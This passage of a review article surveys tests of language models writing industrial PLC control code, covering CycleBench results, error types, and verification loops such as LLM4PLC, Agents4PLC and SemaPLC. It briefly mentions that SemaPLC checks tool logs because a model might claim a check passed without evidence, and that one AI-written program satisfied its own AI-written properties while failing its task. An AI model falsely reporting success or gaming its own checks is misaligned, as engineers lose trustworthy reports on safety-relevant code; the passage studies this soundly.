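The June paper also compares the tool's speed with that of nuXmv, one of the model checkers that PLCverif can call. These are the times for proving the correct version of each program:

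| Program | Rungs | Integer timer or counter variables | ESBMC-PLC+ | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 4 | 0 | 0.05 s | 0.04 s |
| Bottle filling | 10 | 2 | 0.04 s | 86 s |
| Elevator | 16 | 2 | 0.19 s | 86 s |
| Traffic light | 21 | 8 | 0.19 s | no result after 120 s |

nuXmv was slightly faster on the program without integers and hundreds of times slower on those with two. However, Dantas and colleagues used their own translator to prepare the programs for nuXmv, and did not run PLCverif itself, which shrinks a model before passing it on. When Dantas and colleagues did run PLCverif, for their October paper, with the related checker NuSMV, it needed at most 2 seconds for each of 207 benchmark programs, including ten with timers. The two sets of programs may differ, so the results don't contradict each other outright, but the June figures are weak evidence that PLCverif is slow.

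The June paper also describes ESBMC-PLC+ as giving strictly stronger guarantees than PLCverif. The October paper's results on paired-counter programs are evidence against this, because only PLCverif with NuSMV could prove the correct programs correct.

The test programs are small, and most are synthetic. The June evaluation used 18 programs. The October benchmark has 241 program variants, 217 of which Dantas and colleagues wrote themselves. Only 13 of its 127 safety proofs involve a timer or counter. Of the 24 variants from other sources, the tool gave a correct verdict on ten and rejected seven as unsupported. It reported the remaining seven as safe, but a second run showed that an integer could overflow in each, so the researchers did not count those proofs as correct. None of the programs came from a commercial development environment.

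The same project has found one real error in published code, in the stairwell-light controller whose timer an earlier version of the verifier had skipped. The program ships as an example with the CONTROLLINO, a small commercial PLC. Besides the motion sensor, the controller has two push buttons, and pressing either one should toggle a stored bit that switches the light on or off.

In October, Dantas and colleagues found that the buttons cannot turn on the light. When someone presses a button, the program sets the bit because it was off. The next instruction, which is meant to clear the bit if it was already on, reads the new value and clears it in the same scan, so the bit is off at the end of every scan. The verifier had warned that both instructions could act in one scan.

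Four months earlier, *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) had reported three properties of this program as proved. One was false because of the skipped timer. The other two concerned what must hold while the stored bit is on. The bit is never on, so they were true but did not show whether the light works. The October version checks for such empty proofs automatically and found two among the 207 benchmark properties it could examine.

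A second example has an error in the specification that the researchers appear to have missed. To demonstrate the ST route, they wrote a program that runs motor A, waits two seconds, then stops A and starts motor B. They checked that the two motors never run together and that B never runs while A is off. Together, these properties forbid B from ever running. The tool reported a violation of the second property in 118 milliseconds. In the June paper, they call this a real safety defect that lasts for a single scan. But in the printed program, B stays on and A stays off until somebody presses stop, which is the purpose of the sequence. The verifier correctly found that the program violated the property, but the property itself was wrong, as it was in seven of the 11 failures at CERN.

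### From human-written to AI-written programs

These projects show that model checking finds real errors in industrial control logic, including logic that had passed its tests and was already in use, but they don't show how many errors it misses. A checker can find only violations of the properties it is given, so the 11 failures among 52 requirements are not an error rate for the OnOff block, and the 30 proofs about the nitrogen program don't rule out violations of requirements that weren't checked. To estimate how many errors model checking misses, researchers would need programs whose errors they already knew, or years of fault records from plants that run verified code.

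Most of the reports also come from the people who built the tools, and a project that found nothing or ran out of memory makes a less attractive paper. Fernández Adiego and colleagues nonetheless conclude that model checking cannot be the sole basis for certifying a system, partly because nobody has formally verified the established model checkers. They add that developers tend to dismiss a counterexample as spurious when they cannot easily confirm it.

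A language model could plausibly make any of the program errors described here, such as leaving out parentheses or a condition, or putting two instructions in an order that cancels their effect. GPT-4o's shift register, for example, failed because its assignments were in the wrong order.

AI-written programs may contain a different mix of errors. Testing had already removed the easy ones from the OnOff block, so those that remained tended to need unusual combinations of inputs. A program newly generated by a language model has not had that testing, and ordinary tests might catch many of its errors as well as formal verification would. It might also contain misreadings of the request that an engineer who knew the plant would never make, and for which nobody thought to write a property. The CERN and GSI programs came with requirements from people who knew the equipment well, whereas someone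 who asks a chatbot for a pump controller in two sentences has much less to check the answer against. Only experiments on AI-written programs can determine how much these differences matter.

### Is it too expensive for an ordinary plant?

CERN and GSI are large physics laboratories, and CERN had the resources to build its own verifier. Engineers at a food factory with a control team of two might reasonably ask whether formal verification is practical for them.

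Verification tools now hide most of the mathematics. Once a user has imported the program and filled in a requirement sentence, PLCverif does the rest automatically and reports any counterexample in the program's own variable names. Darvas and colleagues also set it up to repeat every check whenever a developer commits a new version, and to email the results. Repeated checks take almost no staff time, which would be useful if a language model rewrites the code often. PLCverif has been free to download since 2020.

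A plant can also buy the expertise instead of training its own staff, as GSI did. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues let engineers write requirements in formats already recommended by IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries. One is the cause-and-effect matrix, a table showing which inputs should trigger which outputs. They call the service cost-effective, but their one customer was another accelerator laboratory, so the claim is untested for a small factory.

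Verification still takes work when a tool hides the mathematics. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported that, as of 2021, PLCverif supported 55% of the instructions in one language for Siemens's newer controllers and 25% in another. The 25% figure understates the coverage because it leaves out basic arithmetic and logic. Counterexamples from programs with many interacting variables were long, and it was hard to see which part of the code had caused the failure. On the accelerator access system, experts sometimes found it very hard to confirm what the program was supposed to do.

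That last difficulty is probably the main expense for a plant whose only specification is a page of prose. The published times cover only computation, so the hours engineers spend writing requirements and investigating failures would be a better guide to cost. Some of those hours would be needed even without formal methods, since someone has to decide what a safety interlock should do before a person or a language model can write it properly. Darvas and colleagues point out that testing can be the better choice when a couple of test cases are enough to check a requirement. A small plant could therefore reserve model checking for its trips and interlocks, where a rare combination of inputs can injure someone, and test the rest.

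## Tests of AI-written programs against reference programs

Early tests of language models on PLC code depended on people's judgement of the answers. Three researchers at ABB, which makes industrial control systems, sent 100 requests to GPT-4 for *ChatGPT for PLC/DCS Control Logic Generation* (Koziolek, Gruener and Ashiwal, 2023). They graded the answers by hand from 1 to 5 and compiled only selected programs. They gave full marks to a traffic-light program that never turned on its yellow light, and attributed the omission to a vague request.

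In *Generating PLC Code with Universal Large Language Models* (2024), Tran, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 three attempts at each of 21 tasks and ran the resulting programs in CODESYS. Of the 63 programs, 28 worked. The number rose to 36 after they told GPT-4 which variables to use and which common mistakes to avoid. Most errors in the study were in syntax, such as `ELSE IF` where Structured Text requires `ELSIF`.

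Programs that fail to compile can't reach a controller, so programs that compile but behave wrongly are more dangerous. Chen and colleagues set out to count them with CycleBench, an automated test from October 2026 that compares each AI-written program with a reference program assumed to be correct.

### How CycleBench works

In each of the 301 tasks, the model receives the description and the list of inputs and outputs, but not the reference program or the scenarios. The scenarios are sequences of input values meant to reach time limits, priority conflicts and similar situations. To build the tasks, Chen and colleagues collected 591 ST programs from GitHub, open-source tools and earlier research. They dropped programs that would not run or that resembled others too closely, then selected from the rest by hand. Two PLC engineers reviewed the descriptions and corrected some of them, along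 with some of the programs.

The test software compiles the AI-written program and the reference with MATIEC and gives both the same starting values. For each scan it sets the same inputs, advances a simulated clock by the same interval, runs both programs once and compares every output. A single output difference in any scan fails the task, though internal variables may differ. The whole test has 684 scenarios and 61,424 scans. The reference supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to work them out for each scan, but any mistake in the reference counts as correct behaviour.

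### Programs that compile but behave wrongly

Chen and colleagues tested eight models in September 2026. The table shows each model's results from one attempt per task, followed by its pass rate with CycleGen, the team's method for choosing among several attempts.

| Model | Compiled | Passed | Share of compiled programs that failed | Passed with CycleGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% | 12.7% | 86.7% |
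| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 8.8% | 86.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.0% | 79.7% | 10.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.1% | 12.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% | 13.8% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.4% | 71.1% | 11.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 69.8% | 12.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.1% | 58.5% | 15.4% | 73.8% |

The researchers also ran adapted versions of three published methods, LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, without formal verification. Together with direct requests, the four methods produced 9,632 results. Of these, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed, so about one in seven programs that compiled did not behave like the reference.

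The LLM4PLC version, which uses compiler feedback, raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.93% to 90.53%, but did not improve the pass rate, which was 74.42%, compared with 74.63% for direct requests.

Newer models seem to have improved mainly at writing code that compiles. GPT-5.5 failed to produce a compiling program for 10 tasks, compared with 47 for the older GPT-4o. But 37 of GPT-5.5's compiled programs behaved wrongly, compared with 35 of GPT-4o's. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.5, because the tasks for which only it produced a compiling program are probably harder. Chen and colleagues did not test the strongest models available by late 2026, which may well do better.

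The pass rate also depends on the length of the program. These are the combined results for all eight models with direct requests:

| Length of the reference program | Tasks | Compiled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 lines | 75 | 90.83% | 87.17% |
| 21–40 lines | 145 | 88.62% | 80.43% |
| 41–80 lines | 54 | 72.92% | 54.63% |
| More than 80 lines | 27 | 72.69% | 48.61% |

In the longest group, a third of the programs that compiled were wrong. The longest reference program has 170 lines, and CERN's nitrogen program is about a hundred times as long. Engineers normally build large programs from smaller blocks, so the downward trend can't reliably be extrapolated to programs of that size. But the high scores on short blocks are also a poor guide to how well AI would write whole applications.

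*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on specialised programming languages, including 31 tasks in ST. The best model, DeepSeek-v3.2, solved 12 of the 31 (39%). GLM-4.7 solved six (19%), whereas its successor, GLM-5.2, passed about 80% of CycleBench. Part of that difference must come from the newer model, but the tasks, the compiler and the way of judging programs also differed, and with only 31 tasks, each task changes the score by about three percentage points. A pass rate for AI-written ST is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

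### Types of error

Chen and colleagues examined the programs that five of the models (GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, GLM-5.2 and the two Claude models) wrote in response to direct requests. Among the 146 that failed to compile, the first error message most often concerned a malformed statement (41) or declaration (37). Another 157 ran to the end but gave wrong outputs, and a reviewer assigned each of these a main cause:

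| Main cause | Programs |
|---|---|
| Updating outputs | 43 |
| Arithmetic or boundary values | 35 |
| Timing, or the order of calls to function blocks | 25 |
| Reset or priority | 15 |
| Keeping or overwriting stored values | 14 |
| Detecting the moment a signal switches | 13 |
| Starting values | 9 |
| Rounding | 3 |

The three rounding cases are numerical disagreements, which do not necessarily indicate faulty logic. The other categories overlap because one program can contain several mistakes. A second person independently labelled 40 of the programs and agreed with the first on 33.

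Chen and colleagues did not run a model checker on the programs, but the causes of the errors give some idea of how many it would catch. Mistakes in reset or priority look like the easiest to catch, because a short property exposes them. Writing the property "Whenever reset is on, the output is off" requires no knowledge of how the program works, and the same kind of property exposed the fault in the fill-valve program.

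Arithmetic errors are harder to catch with properties. A property that catches a wrong average has to define the average, so the engineer ends up writing much of the program a second time. The error in GPT-4o's shift register falls between the easier cases and arithmetic in difficulty. A checker would find it if a property stated that each bit must take its neighbour's previous value, but not if the only property covered what happens on reset. Timing errors are difficult for a different reason, because the verifier has to model the timers correctly, and early versions of ESBMC-PLC did not.

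The 157 failures occurred in 69 of the 301 tasks, whereas failures spread at random would have affected roughly 125. Different models therefore tend to fail on the same tasks, although not necessarily in the same way. If an engineer has one model check another's work, the second model may struggle on the same tasks as the first. Misleading task descriptions could also explain the overlap. The reviewer looked at the descriptions and still judged all but the three rounding cases to be programming errors, but this was one person's judgement.

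### Errors that last a few scans

Many of the wrong programs were wrong only briefly. GPT-4o's shift register, for example, was wrong for only two scans before a reset hid the error. Another example is a light with a motion sensor. The program should use an off-delay timer, which switches its output on together with its input and keeps it on for a set time after the input goes off. The AI-written program called the timer before passing it the current sensor signal, so the light came on one scan late:

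| Scan | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion signal | off | on | on | off |
| Light, reference program | off | on | on | on |
| Light, AI-written program | off | off | on | on |

Only scan 7 differs. A test that looked at the outputs in scans 8 and 9 would find nothing wrong.

To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues compared only some of the scans in the recorded outputs of the 157 failing programs. When they compared only the last scan of each scenario, they missed 98 of the programs. They missed 34 when they compared the first, the last and every fifth scan, and 11 when they compared every second scan. Shifting the starting point changed which errors they missed, and with every fifth scan the number missed ranged from 19 to 44.

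Checking only the last scan misses many failures because control programs tend to return to a resting state. After a reset, a correct program and a faulty one may both have every output off. In 144 of the 157 failures, the two programs' outputs matched again at some point after the faulty program's had gone wrong. The last-scan check missed 31 of the 43 errors in updating outputs and 8 of the 13 errors in detecting when a signal switches.

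Whether such brief errors matter in a plant depends on what the output controls, and CycleBench does not include that information. A light that comes on one scan late is harmless, but CycleBench still fails the program, so its pass rates probably understate how many programs would be good enough to use. However, 59 of the 157 programs were still wrong at the end of at least one scenario, and even a brief error can have lasting effects. If the faulty output feeds a counter, one extra pulse makes every later count wrong.

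### Choosing among several attempts

Since the same request can produce different programs, a user can ask several times and pick the best one. CycleGen automates this. The model first writes a small set of tests from the task description, with input values and expected outputs, covering at most 40 scans. It then writes five programs in a separate session, without access to the tests. Each program that does not compile gets one repair attempt, guided by the compiler's error messages. CycleGen runs the programs on the tests and returns the one that does best, or the earliest if there is a tie.

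This raised the pass rate for the eight models together from 74.63% to 83.31%. It also used more than nine times as much text, counting what the models read and wrote. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see where the gain came from:

| Method | Passed |
|---|---|
| One program | 74.63% |
| First of five programs that compiles | 79.94% |
| The same, with repairs | 81.69% |
| CycleGen: with repairs and tests | 83.31% |

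More than half of the improvement came from having spare programs to use when the first one did not compile. The tests, the only part of CycleGen that checks how the programs behave, added 1.62 percentage points.

The AI-written tests added so little partly because they were often wrong. In a trial on 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran the reference programs on 138 of the AI-written test sets. The reference program passed every test in 75 sets, so nearly half the sets contained at least one expected output that the correct program did not produce. They also planted small errors in reference programs. Test sets that accepted the original program rejected the faulty version in 99 of 135 cases. These tests are good enough to rank programs, but an engineer who used them as acceptance tests would reject some correct programs and accept some faulty ones.

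Better tests would not have helped much either, because in about 14% of cases none of the five programs matched the reference. Generating eight programs instead of five increased the cost by 39% and slightly lowered the pass rate. With GPT-5.5, CycleGen left 37 programs that compiled but behaved wrongly, the same number as before. Repeated attempts seem better at correcting slips, such as a forgotten declaration, than at correcting a misunderstanding that recurs in every attempt.

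*Agentic AI Architecture Concepts for the Engineering of Automation Systems*, a June 2026 benchmark from TU Dresden, compared seven set-ups on two laboratory automation systems, from plain prompting to teams of AI agents with access to engineering tools. Access to the tools and feedback from them made the results substantially more reliable. Adding more agents did not consistently improve correctness, and a single agent offered the best balance of correctness and cost.

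### Prompts and graphical languages

Better prompts might also improve the code. The broadest comparison for PLCs is *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming*, which tested 21 techniques on 25 use cases for Siemens and Beckhoff controllers. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs in ST and in instruction list, an older language that resembles assembly code. Compared with unstructured prompts, the paper's proposed approach more than doubled safety compliance scores and cut manual correction work by nearly half. Prompt structure also affected correctness more than the choice of model did.

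However, these scores combine ratings by language models, expert review and BLEU, a measure of how much wording a text shares with a reference text, rather than results from running the programs. Shared wording is weak evidence that control logic is correct. For example, the two versions of the fill-valve program contain the same lines in a different order, and one lets the tank overflow.

Tran and colleagues scored programs with a different similarity measure and also ran them. With improved prompts, Google's Bard scored slightly higher on similarity than GPT-4, but 4 of Bard's 63 programs worked, compared with 36 of GPT-4's.

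Their increase from 28 to 36 working programs is better evidence that prompts matter, though it comes from one old model and 21 tasks. Better prompts may not help in every language. Zhou and colleagues tried improved prompts on all 18 languages in their benchmark. The share of correct programs rose by 2.4 percentage points on average but fell in six languages.

There is much less evidence on graphical languages. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, also from TU Dresden in June 2026, compared ST with function block diagrams. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3 wrote programs in a standard file format that CODESYS can import. The researchers recorded whether each program imported, compiled and did what the task required.

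The models could write working Structured Text (ST) programs for a wide range of tasks, and they did better when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. They made more mistakes with function block diagrams, because a diagram file records every connection as a reference from one element to another, and the model must keep many references consistent. In ST, it only has to repeat a variable's name. If a plant's rules keep ST out of its safety systems, as CERN's did, the models would probably do worse there than their ST pass rates suggest.

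### Agreement with a reference can mislead

The median CycleBench task is small, with two inputs, two outputs, a 29-line reference program and a single scenario of 15 scans. Only 32 of the 301 tasks use timers, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 301 are safety functions. Earlier tests had few safety functions. One of Tran and colleagues' 21 tasks was an interlock. Comparing outputs also leaves out the machine they control, which *PLCWorld* (2026) simulates.

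Many of the reference programs come from public websites, so the models may have seen them during training. Fraunhofer's *Setting the Standard for AI-Generated Control Code*, an update on a German research project, recommends using unpublished reference programs where possible, which would reduce that risk. It also points out that companies usually report how well their models write Python or Java, but not PLC languages.

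Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, tested whether Claude was reciting programs from memory. They asked it to reconstruct 47 ST programs using only recordings of their inputs and outputs. For ten of the tasks, they secretly changed the original program's behaviour but kept its name. Recited answers would have followed the original, but Claude's matched the altered version in 98% of scans and the original in 41%. Simple recall is therefore an unlikely explanation for those results, though the test does not rule it out for CycleBench.

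In the same experiment, programs that matched their reference on recorded data often failed to match it on other inputs. Each recording covered 4,000 scans, and 43 of the 47 reconstructions reproduced theirs exactly. Chang and Khan then tried inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault or a counter driven to its maximum. Only 12 of the 47 still matched in every scan. One pulse generator had matched its entire recording but matched the reference in only 13% of scans with the new inputs.

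The errors were mostly in branches that the recordings had never reached. When the researchers added a second recording that did reach them, agreement on new inputs of that kind rose from 80% to 98% for the 31 programs they retried. Claude had no description to work from, so it could not have known what those branches should do. A model given a description should make fewer such errors. But CycleBench also cannot detect mistakes in branches that its scenarios never reach.

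Reference programs can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues ran AI-written tests on them and found that one program never finishes its scan for certain inputs. A real controller would normally stop with a fault in that case. CycleBench's own scenario for that task does not include those inputs, so an AI-written program with the same endless loop would pass.

Thirty of the programs that Chang and Khan used contain interlocks and come with a total of 275 written rules, 201 of them about safety. The researchers replayed the programs on all their recordings and checked the rules. The original programs broke two rules. In one case, an operator could set a system's capacity below the number of items already in it, and in the other, the upper of two alarm limits could be set below the lower one. An AI-written program that copied either fault would have scored as correct. The first reconstructions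 broke 25 of the rules, even though nearly all of the 47 reconstructions had matched their recordings perfectly. After the second recording, the number of broken rules fell to four.

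## Experiments that put a formal verifier behind the AI

Existing formal tools can catch errors in AI-written control programs if someone has stated the right properties and the tool supports everything the program uses. There is much less evidence that returning the tool's findings to the language model improves the programs. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on 117 tasks with seven language models. The system with a model checker in its loop passed 63.9% of the tasks on average, and one that relied on compiler messages passed 62.4%.

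Most experiments report only how many final programs pass, which mixes several effects. A verifier may find a real error that the model then fails to fix. The model may also fix it but introduce another error that no property covers. The pass rate can also rise just because more programs compile.

### The loop, step by step

The fill-valve program shows how such a loop works. Suppose a language model returns the faulty version, in which the start command comes last. The compiler accepts it, but the model checker returns the counterexample in which the operator presses start while the tank is full. The system sends this back to the language model and asks for a repair, which might look like this:

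```
IF Start AND NOT HighLevel THEN
    Valve := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

The change removes the reported case, but on the next round the checker returns a second counterexample, in which the operator presses start during an emergency stop. Swapping the two `IF` statements would have fixed both cases. Deleting the start command would also have fixed both, and without a reachability property the loop would accept that program too.

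The loop ends when the program passes or reaches the limit on attempts. Inconclusive results are hard to handle in this loop because they come without a counterexample. The model can only rewrite the program and run the verifier again. The new version might get a conclusive result because it leaves out the timer that caused the trouble, whether or not the plant needs that timer.

### Checking a design and checking the code

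An early system of this kind, *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), came from the University of California, Irvine, and Siemens. It had a language model plan the program as states and transitions, then write it in ST. MATIEC checked the syntax, and the system returned compiler errors to the model one at a time, because a single missing semicolon can cause further errors. The last step used the model checker nuXmv.

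nuXmv does not read ST, so a language model also wrote the formal model for it, working from the plain-language description of the plant. Fakih and colleagues describe no step that translates the finished program into that model. The proof therefore covers the design, and the code may differ from it. For the fill valve, a language model could give nuXmv the correct formula, V′ = (V ∨ S) ∧ ¬(H ∨ E), and still write the two `IF` statements in the wrong order. nuXmv would prove the property and the tank would overflow.

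The paper's best-known result is a rise in "generation success", the share of 40 test programs that the compiler accepted, from 47% to 72%. Experts also rated the correctness of GPT-4's programs at 7.75 out of 10 with the pipeline and 2.25 without it. The team ran one program on a model warehouse in its laboratory.

A published excerpt from the warehouse program shows a repair to the logic. The plan was for the sequence to start when someone presses the red button and the arm is not already holding a component. The first program tested only the button, and the corrected one tested both conditions. Fakih and colleagues credit the compiler and nuXmv jointly with the corrections in this excerpt, and they don't count the errors nuXmv found.

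*AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test in which another team ran LLM4PLC with GPT-4o and no human help. On a set of 23 tasks, only 36% of its programs compiled, and fewer than 5% passed verification. GPT-4o had trouble writing valid formal models and specifications, and Yang and colleagues concluded that this step still needed a person.

Those 23 tasks came from *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), whose system checks the code directly. It divides the work among AI agents that look up reference material, plan, and write, debug and validate the program. The validating agent uses PLCverif, which translates the ST program into a formal model by fixed rules, so the language model cannot make the formal model more correct than the program it wrote.

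With GPT-4o, Agents4PLC passed 50% of the easy tasks and 28.6% of the medium ones, for a total of ten out of 23. GPT-4o alone also passed ten when Yang and colleagues gave it the same tasks. The two results come from different papers and may involve different versions of GPT-4o, but they provide no evidence that the loop helped. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments had barely tested the debugging agent, which is supposed to repair code that fails a check. They published a journal version in 2026, and their benchmark has grown to 117 tasks.

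In Agents4PLC, an AI agent writes the properties that the program is checked against, and these can contain the same mistake as the program. In the simulated plant of *PLCWorld*, one Agents4PLC program satisfied the properties that Agents4PLC had generated for it but could not complete its task.

In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Farrell and colleagues tested this step separately, on code that no language model had written. They used a conventional code generator to turn the designs of nine aerospace control systems from Lockheed Martin into C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then turned each plain-language requirement into a more precise statement that a person could review, and turned that statement into assertions in the C code, which the verifier ESBMC checked.

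The method reached 46.5% verification accuracy, about the same as a NASA toolchain that needs people for several steps, and raised fewer false alarms. Claude could also express requirements that were awkward to express in the NASA tools, for instance by adding a variable that counts events. But the models sometimes misread a requirement, and Wang and colleagues concluded that good requirements documents and human monitoring were still essential. A loop that runs on AI-written properties without review would carry over those misreadings.

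### Scores from an independent verifier

Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every system against properties that none had seen. Their benchmark has 607 properties for the 117 tasks, after engineers corrected faulty properties in the original. PLCverif translated each program, and nuXmv checked it. PLCverif's default checker is bounded, as Dantas and colleagues point out, but nuXmv is not.

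Tu and colleagues also entered a system of their own, SemaPLC, which they developed at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA. SemaPLC has no formal verifier in its loop. It uses three other checks:

- The language model compares its program with the request, following a checklist that engineers wrote. The checklist covers, for example, commands that must never be on together, what actuators do during an alarm, and whether a fault leads to a safe state.
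- A compiler builds the program.
- A test copy runs in a live PLC runtime. The system forces inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with what the request implies.

When a check fails, SemaPLC repairs the code, at most twice for each check. Any edit, however small, cancels all earlier results, so SemaPLC has to run the checks again. The model cannot pass a check just by reporting success, because SemaPLC looks for evidence in the log of what the tools did. At the end, SemaPLC confirms that the delivered file is identical to the one that last compiled.

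These are the shares of the 117 tasks that passed:

| Language model | SemaPLC | SemaPLC without its skills and tools | Agents4PLC | AutoPLC | LLM4PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% | 44.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.1% | 63.2% | 74.4% | 59.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75.2% | 62.4% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 13.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.2% | 60.7% | 55.6% | 65.0% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.2% | 55.6% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 43.6% |
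| MiniMax-M2.7 | 69.2% | 39.3% | 53.8% | 49.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.5% | 34.2% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 41.0% |
| Mean | 72.6% | 55.3% | 63.9% | 62.4% | 30.2% |

SemaPLC came first with every model, but with GPT-5.5 it led AutoPLC by only 96 tasks to 93. Tu and colleagues did not measure how much results vary when a system repeats the same tasks, and they treat small differences as descriptive only.

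Tu and colleagues count a program as passing if the verifier proves at least 80% of its properties, a threshold they took from Agents4PLC. The tasks average about five properties, and a program with five can pass with one unproved.

That is no basis for accepting a safety function, though it may be a reasonable way to compare language models. Consider a high-pressure trip with five properties: the relief valve opens at the limit, it stays open when the pressure falls, it closes only after a manual reset, a lamp shows that the trip has acted, and the valve stays closed in normal operation. A program could fail to open the valve at the limit and still reach 80%, because the score gives the lamp the same weight as the valve. An engineer would need all five properties to hold before accepting the trip. Tu and colleagues do not report how many programs satisfied every property, so the share that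 would meet this standard is unknown, though it cannot be higher than the published pass rate.

**What the verifier could not decide.** The score counts an inconclusive result as a failure. To see how often this happened, Tu and colleagues examined a separate pool of 1,293 programs that SemaPLC had delivered:

| Programs | Number | Properties | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers or real numbers | 916 | 4,653 | 24.3% |
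| With real numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 13.0% |
| With on-delay timers | 32 | 174 | 100% |

The verifier did not settle a single property of a program with a timer, mainly because of unsupported patterns and failed translations. Model checking can handle some timer programs. In the October tests by Dantas and colleagues, PLCverif with the related checker NuSMV gave verdicts on ten small ones. Still, the failures show that engineers should try a verifier on the kind of code they expect before they rely on it. Safety functions often have time limits, such as the two seconds that IEC allows for opening the valve on its pressure vessel, and programmers commonly use timers to monitor them.

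In the simplest group of programs, which contain neither timers nor real numbers, nearly a quarter of the properties were still inconclusive, a larger share than in the programs with real numbers. Across the whole pool the share was about 23%, close to SemaPLC's average failure rate of 27%. If the inconclusive results were concentrated in certain programs, many of the failures could be programs the verifier was unable to analyse rather than ones it found to be wrong. The published numbers combine satisfied and violated properties under "conclusive", so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

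They also don't show how many errors the verifier misses. Researchers could measure this by taking programs known to be wrong, such as the 157 that Chen and colleagues collected, writing properties from the task descriptions alone, and counting how many of the programs the verifier rejects.

### Whether the feedback produces better programs

The most relevant difference between Agents4PLC and AutoPLC is that the verifier PLCverif guides Agents4PLC's repairs, while AutoPLC uses only compiler messages. They also differ in other ways, including their prompts, their reference material and the number of attempts they allow. In the SemaPLC comparison, Agents4PLC did better with three of the seven models, AutoPLC did better with two, and they tied on the other two. Agents4PLC might have had an advantage because PLCverif also did the scoring, and Agents4PLC could have learned to avoid constructs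 that PLCverif rejects.

The formal checks also took time. Agents4PLC needed 454 seconds for a typical task and SemaPLC needed 71, and Tu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to PLCverif and nuXmv. The extra time improved the results little in this comparison, though seven or eight minutes would be acceptable if it produced correct trip logic.

A cleaner experiment would give one model the same tasks and number of attempts under two conditions. After each failed attempt, the model would receive the full counterexample in one condition and only a notice of failure in the other. Any difference in the final programs would then be due to the counterexamples.

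Other kinds of feedback have clearer effects, mainly on compilation. AutoPLC sends each program to the vendor's software, Siemens TIA Portal or CODESYS, and repairs errors in declarations first because these often cause the others. It also gives the model worked examples and descriptions of the vendor's functions. On 151 tasks in Siemens's version of ST, 15% of the programs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone compiled, compared with 93% from AutoPLC using the same model and 66% from AutoPLC without the repair loop.

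Programs that compiled did not always behave correctly. Yang and colleagues ran test suites on 71 CODESYS tasks for which AutoPLC had produced a compiling program, and AutoPLC's programs passed every test on 35 of them. MapCoder, a general-purpose code generator, passed every test on 34 of the same 71 tasks, although it produced far fewer compiling programs overall.

AutoPLC's results on the 23 Agents4PLC tasks suggest that the worked examples a model sees before writing matter more than the repair loop afterwards. The full system passed verification on 18 tasks. When Yang and colleagues removed the repair loop, it passed 16, and all the programs still compiled. When they removed the worked examples instead, it passed only ten. The set is small, so a difference of two tasks could be chance, but a drop from 18 to ten is less likely to be.

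SemaPLC's skills and tools raised the average pass rate from 55.3% to 72.6%. Much of the gain probably came from more programs compiling, as that share rose from 85.5% to 99.2%. But the pass rate among programs that compiled also rose, from about 65% to about 73%.

Tu and colleagues looked more closely at the individual checks on a second set of 65 tasks, each of which asks for one section of a larger plant program. They ran the AI-written section and a hidden reference in up to six scenarios, including measurements beyond their limits, and calculated how many of the outputs matched. A program that did not run scored zero. They added SemaPLC's checks one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

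| Checks in the loop | Programs that compiled | Outputs missing | Outputs wrong | Outputs correct (dynamic score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 74.7% | 2.1% | 23.1% |
| Review against the request | 70.8% | 60.2% | 9.5% | 30.3% |
| Review and compiler | 83.1% | 39.7% | 16.6% | 43.7% |
| Review, compiler and live tests | 84.6% | 21.5% | 24.4% | 54.1% |

The dynamic score more than doubled, and the last row shows that live tests are useful even when they hardly change the number of programs that compile. But the share of wrong outputs also rose at every step, to nearly a quarter. Most of the improvement came from programs that had previously failed to run or had left an output unconnected, and once these programs produced outputs, some were wrong. The rise suggests that the checks were better at getting programs to run than at correcting what the programs did, but it does not mean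 that the checks damaged the logic.

About 70% of the wrong outputs occurred in scenarios where a measurement went beyond its limit, which is the condition that trips and interlocks exist to handle. The table does not show how many of the scenarios were of this kind. The score also excludes outputs whose names mark them as alarms or faults. It is therefore a weak guide to how well SemaPLC would write a safety function.

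SemaPLC's advantage over Agents4PLC shrinks with stronger models. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC scored 65.4 on the plant sections and Agents4PLC scored 63.6, compared with averages of 52.2 and 30.3 across all seven models. Nearly every program from every system compiled with GPT-5.5 as the model, so a repair loop had less to fix.

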